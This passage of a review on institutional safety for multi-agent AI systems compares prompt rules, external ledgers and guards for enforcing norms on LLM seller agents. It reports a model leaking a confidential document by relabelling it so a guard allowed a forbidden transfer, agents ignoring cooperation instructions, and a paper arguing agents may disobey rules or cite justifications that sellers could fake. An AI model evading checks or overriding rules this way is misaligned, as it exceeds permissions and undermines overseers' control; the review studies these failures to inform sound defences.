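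The result in the middle row weakens the paper's conclusion that agents must be built to care about others. With neither instruction, the models achieved most of the possible benefit from an unenforced agreement. This may not help a market operator much, since sellers' owners are likely to ask their agents to pursue profit.

In a second experiment, with 900 runs, agents fished from a shared pond. Going from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the group's total gain by about 120 units, while unenforced agreements raised it by about 30. When the fish regrew at a predictable rate, enforced contracts lowered the gain by 28. The models had written poor rules, with overly cautious limits that they rarely renegotiated. This problem is different from the one in the theorem.

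Huang and colleagues used only instructions to make agents prosocial, and a single selfish agent could cause a group to collapse while earning more than the others. An operator would therefore need a way to verify that a newcomer is cooperative. Instructions may not be enough, since *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models disregarded the group's results even when told to cooperate, but responded to tiny incentives.

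### Replacing the agents while the institution stays

The framework paper *Institutional AI* instead proposes moving safety guarantees out of the agents' training and into institutions that operate while the agents run. *Where Reliability Lives* tested whether such guarantees survive drastic changes to the agents.

The researchers built a simulated settlement in which agents draw water and mine and haul ore. A central ledger checks every attempted act against the actual state of the world, then accepts it or refuses it with a reason. They fixed five properties in advance:

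- There is only one accepted history.
- Every refusal of an invalid act comes with a reason.
- An agent's duties can be recovered from the record alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then interfered with the agents in four ways.

| Change to the agents | Effect on behaviour | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the filter on what they remember | beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run | received no invalid attempts |
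| Killed and restarted them mid-task | first accepted act came 20 simulated minutes later | restored their duties, accepted no duplicate work |
| Replaced them with a language model | accepted acts rose from 16–18 to 321–429 in quiet runs | accepted no duplicate work or false claims |
| Gave them false information | 838 to 993 refused attempts per run when they believed it | refused all 5,455 attempts |

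All five properties held in every run. The replacement model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also handled refusals better than the original agents. It made one to three attempts per run to use a resource that another agent had reserved, while the original agents made about 40.

The last row shows that an institution cannot stop its agents from acting on false information. The ledger kept the false information out of the accepted history, but agents that believed it still wasted hundreds of attempts, while agents set to distrust the source wasted none.

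The experiment is good evidence that checks outside an agent can work regardless of how the agent thinks, though only under favourable conditions. The ledger had perfect access to the simulated world, which a market operator lacks, and no agent looked for a way around it. The replacement model made 2,581 claims of completed duties, all of them true, so the check against false claims was never tested. The ledger also refuses acts instead of punishing them, so the experiment supports blocking but does not show that fines would work equally well on any agent. That is doubtful because some language models respond only weakly to sanctions.

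An institution that is independent of its agents can still treat them unjustly. In another part of the study, the researchers kept the agents the same and changed how a tribunal used evidence to determine why parts of a mine had collapsed after sabotage. The tribunal blamed someone innocent in 44 of 107 cases. This fell to 4 when the researchers added a rule that kept track of the earlier reading each warning sign had replaced.

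### Telling violations apart

Even an enforcer with perfect records may respond badly if it considers only the outcome. Three sellers might each give a buyer's address to an outside company. One is selling personal data, another is alerting a recall service that a battery it sold may catch fire, and the third has a software fault. In MaNEA, all three would produce the same event and incur the same fine.

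Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey, and that institutions should respond according to the kind of violation. They distinguish four kinds of disobedience from unintentional violations:

| Kind of violation | How the agent behaves | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | hides it and hopes to avoid the sanction | sanction, and possibly better monitoring |
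| Justified exception | gives a justification and expects no sanction | record the breach, but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | breaks the rule openly, argues for changing it and accepts the sanction | sanction, and pass the protest to those who review the rules |
| Trolling | breaks the rule openly, without giving reasons, and wants the sanction | sanction, but do not count it as a case for reform |
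| Unintentional | gives an excuse | milder response, and clearer information about the rule |

In their system, a monitor first establishes the breach. The enforcer then checks whether the agent's argument is relevant, fits its account of events and agrees with reliable evidence. If so, the enforcer can waive the sanction without changing the norm, as it might for a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. A breach that qualifies for no other category counts as direct.

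Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the system, and they assume that the institution makes no mistakes. Because the system relies on agents' explanations, a profit-seeking seller would have a reason to invent an emergency. The operator would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as a notice from the battery's manufacturer. The system also puts norm-unaware agents at a disadvantage. An agent that does not know a norm exists cannot disobey it in this sense, but it cannot offer an excuse either. Unless its owner steps in, the enforcer will treat an accident as a direct violation.

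### Language models with rules in their prompts

A language model with the market's rules in its prompt resembles a norm-aware agent in that it can state a rule, apply it to an unfamiliar case and explain why it broke the rule. But it has no known component that ranks sanctions against goals, so nobody can prove for it what Alechina and colleagues proved for N-2APL. Researchers can only measure its compliance, which may change with the model or the wording of the prompt.

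*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared rules in prompts with an outside guard. A model had to get work done on a confidential document. It could use a specialist in its own organisation or earn more points by sending the document to a specialist elsewhere, which was usually forbidden without approval. Four models together played 384 episodes in each condition.

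| Condition | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 (7.0%) |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 |
| Detailed rule and the document's original permission in the prompt | 7 (1.8%) |
| Guard that checks the document's current label | 22 (5.7%) |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 |

The detailed rule and the better guard were the two conditions without violations. The models never attempted a forbidden transfer under the detailed rule. With the better guard, they attempted forbidden transfers in 51 episodes, but the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those episodes, the model went on to finish the task legitimately.

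The weaker guard failed because a model could relabel or otherwise transform the document so that its label allowed the transfer. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, committed 18 of the 22 violations, although it had not been told to look for a loophole.

The detailed rule worked far better here than the written ban did for the colluding firms described earlier. One likely reason is that a model lost only one point by obeying, since the forbidden route earned 10 points and asking for approval earned 9. The firms had no such alternative and stood to lose profit by competing.

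Prompts can also have unpredictable effects. Adding the original permission to the prompt gave the models more information, but violations rose from 0 to 7. If the episodes were independent, even 0 violations in 384 episodes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, or 80 leaks in 10,000 orders. A guard with reliable records blocks the forbidden transfer whichever model attempts it, as long as the transfer passes through it.

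### Using both

*A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, connects N-2APL agents to an outside enforcer written in another language, 2OPL. The two communicate through a shared data store, and the agents' actions change the facts in it. When those facts activate a norm, the enforcer adds a notice of the obligation or prohibition, which the agent retrieves and includes in its planning. The enforcer then checks for violations and applies the sanctions, whatever the agent decided. In the paper's example game, a truck that enters a forbidden area loses 500 points.

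The enforcer may use only norms that N-2APL can handle, so that the agents' planning stays fast. For example, prohibitions must be permanent, so the market's address rule would again need changing. MaNEA avoids this restriction when it notifies norm-aware agents, because it does not depend on how they plan.

To combine the approaches, the market operator would send every seller the rule, the deadline and the fine for each order. Norm-aware sellers could use these notices to schedule their work, the owners of language-model sellers could add them to the prompts, and simpler programs could ignore the notices and learn from the fines. The operator would still need fines large enough to deter a selfish seller, since it cannot tell which sellers are selfish. It would also need a way for sellers to submit justifications, because otherwise sellers that can recognise a justified exception would have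 no reason to act on it.

The combination could reduce the violations that the enforcer has to handle. Abdullah X did not test the detailed prompt together with the better guard, so it is unknown how many of the 51 episodes with blocked attempts the prompt would have prevented.
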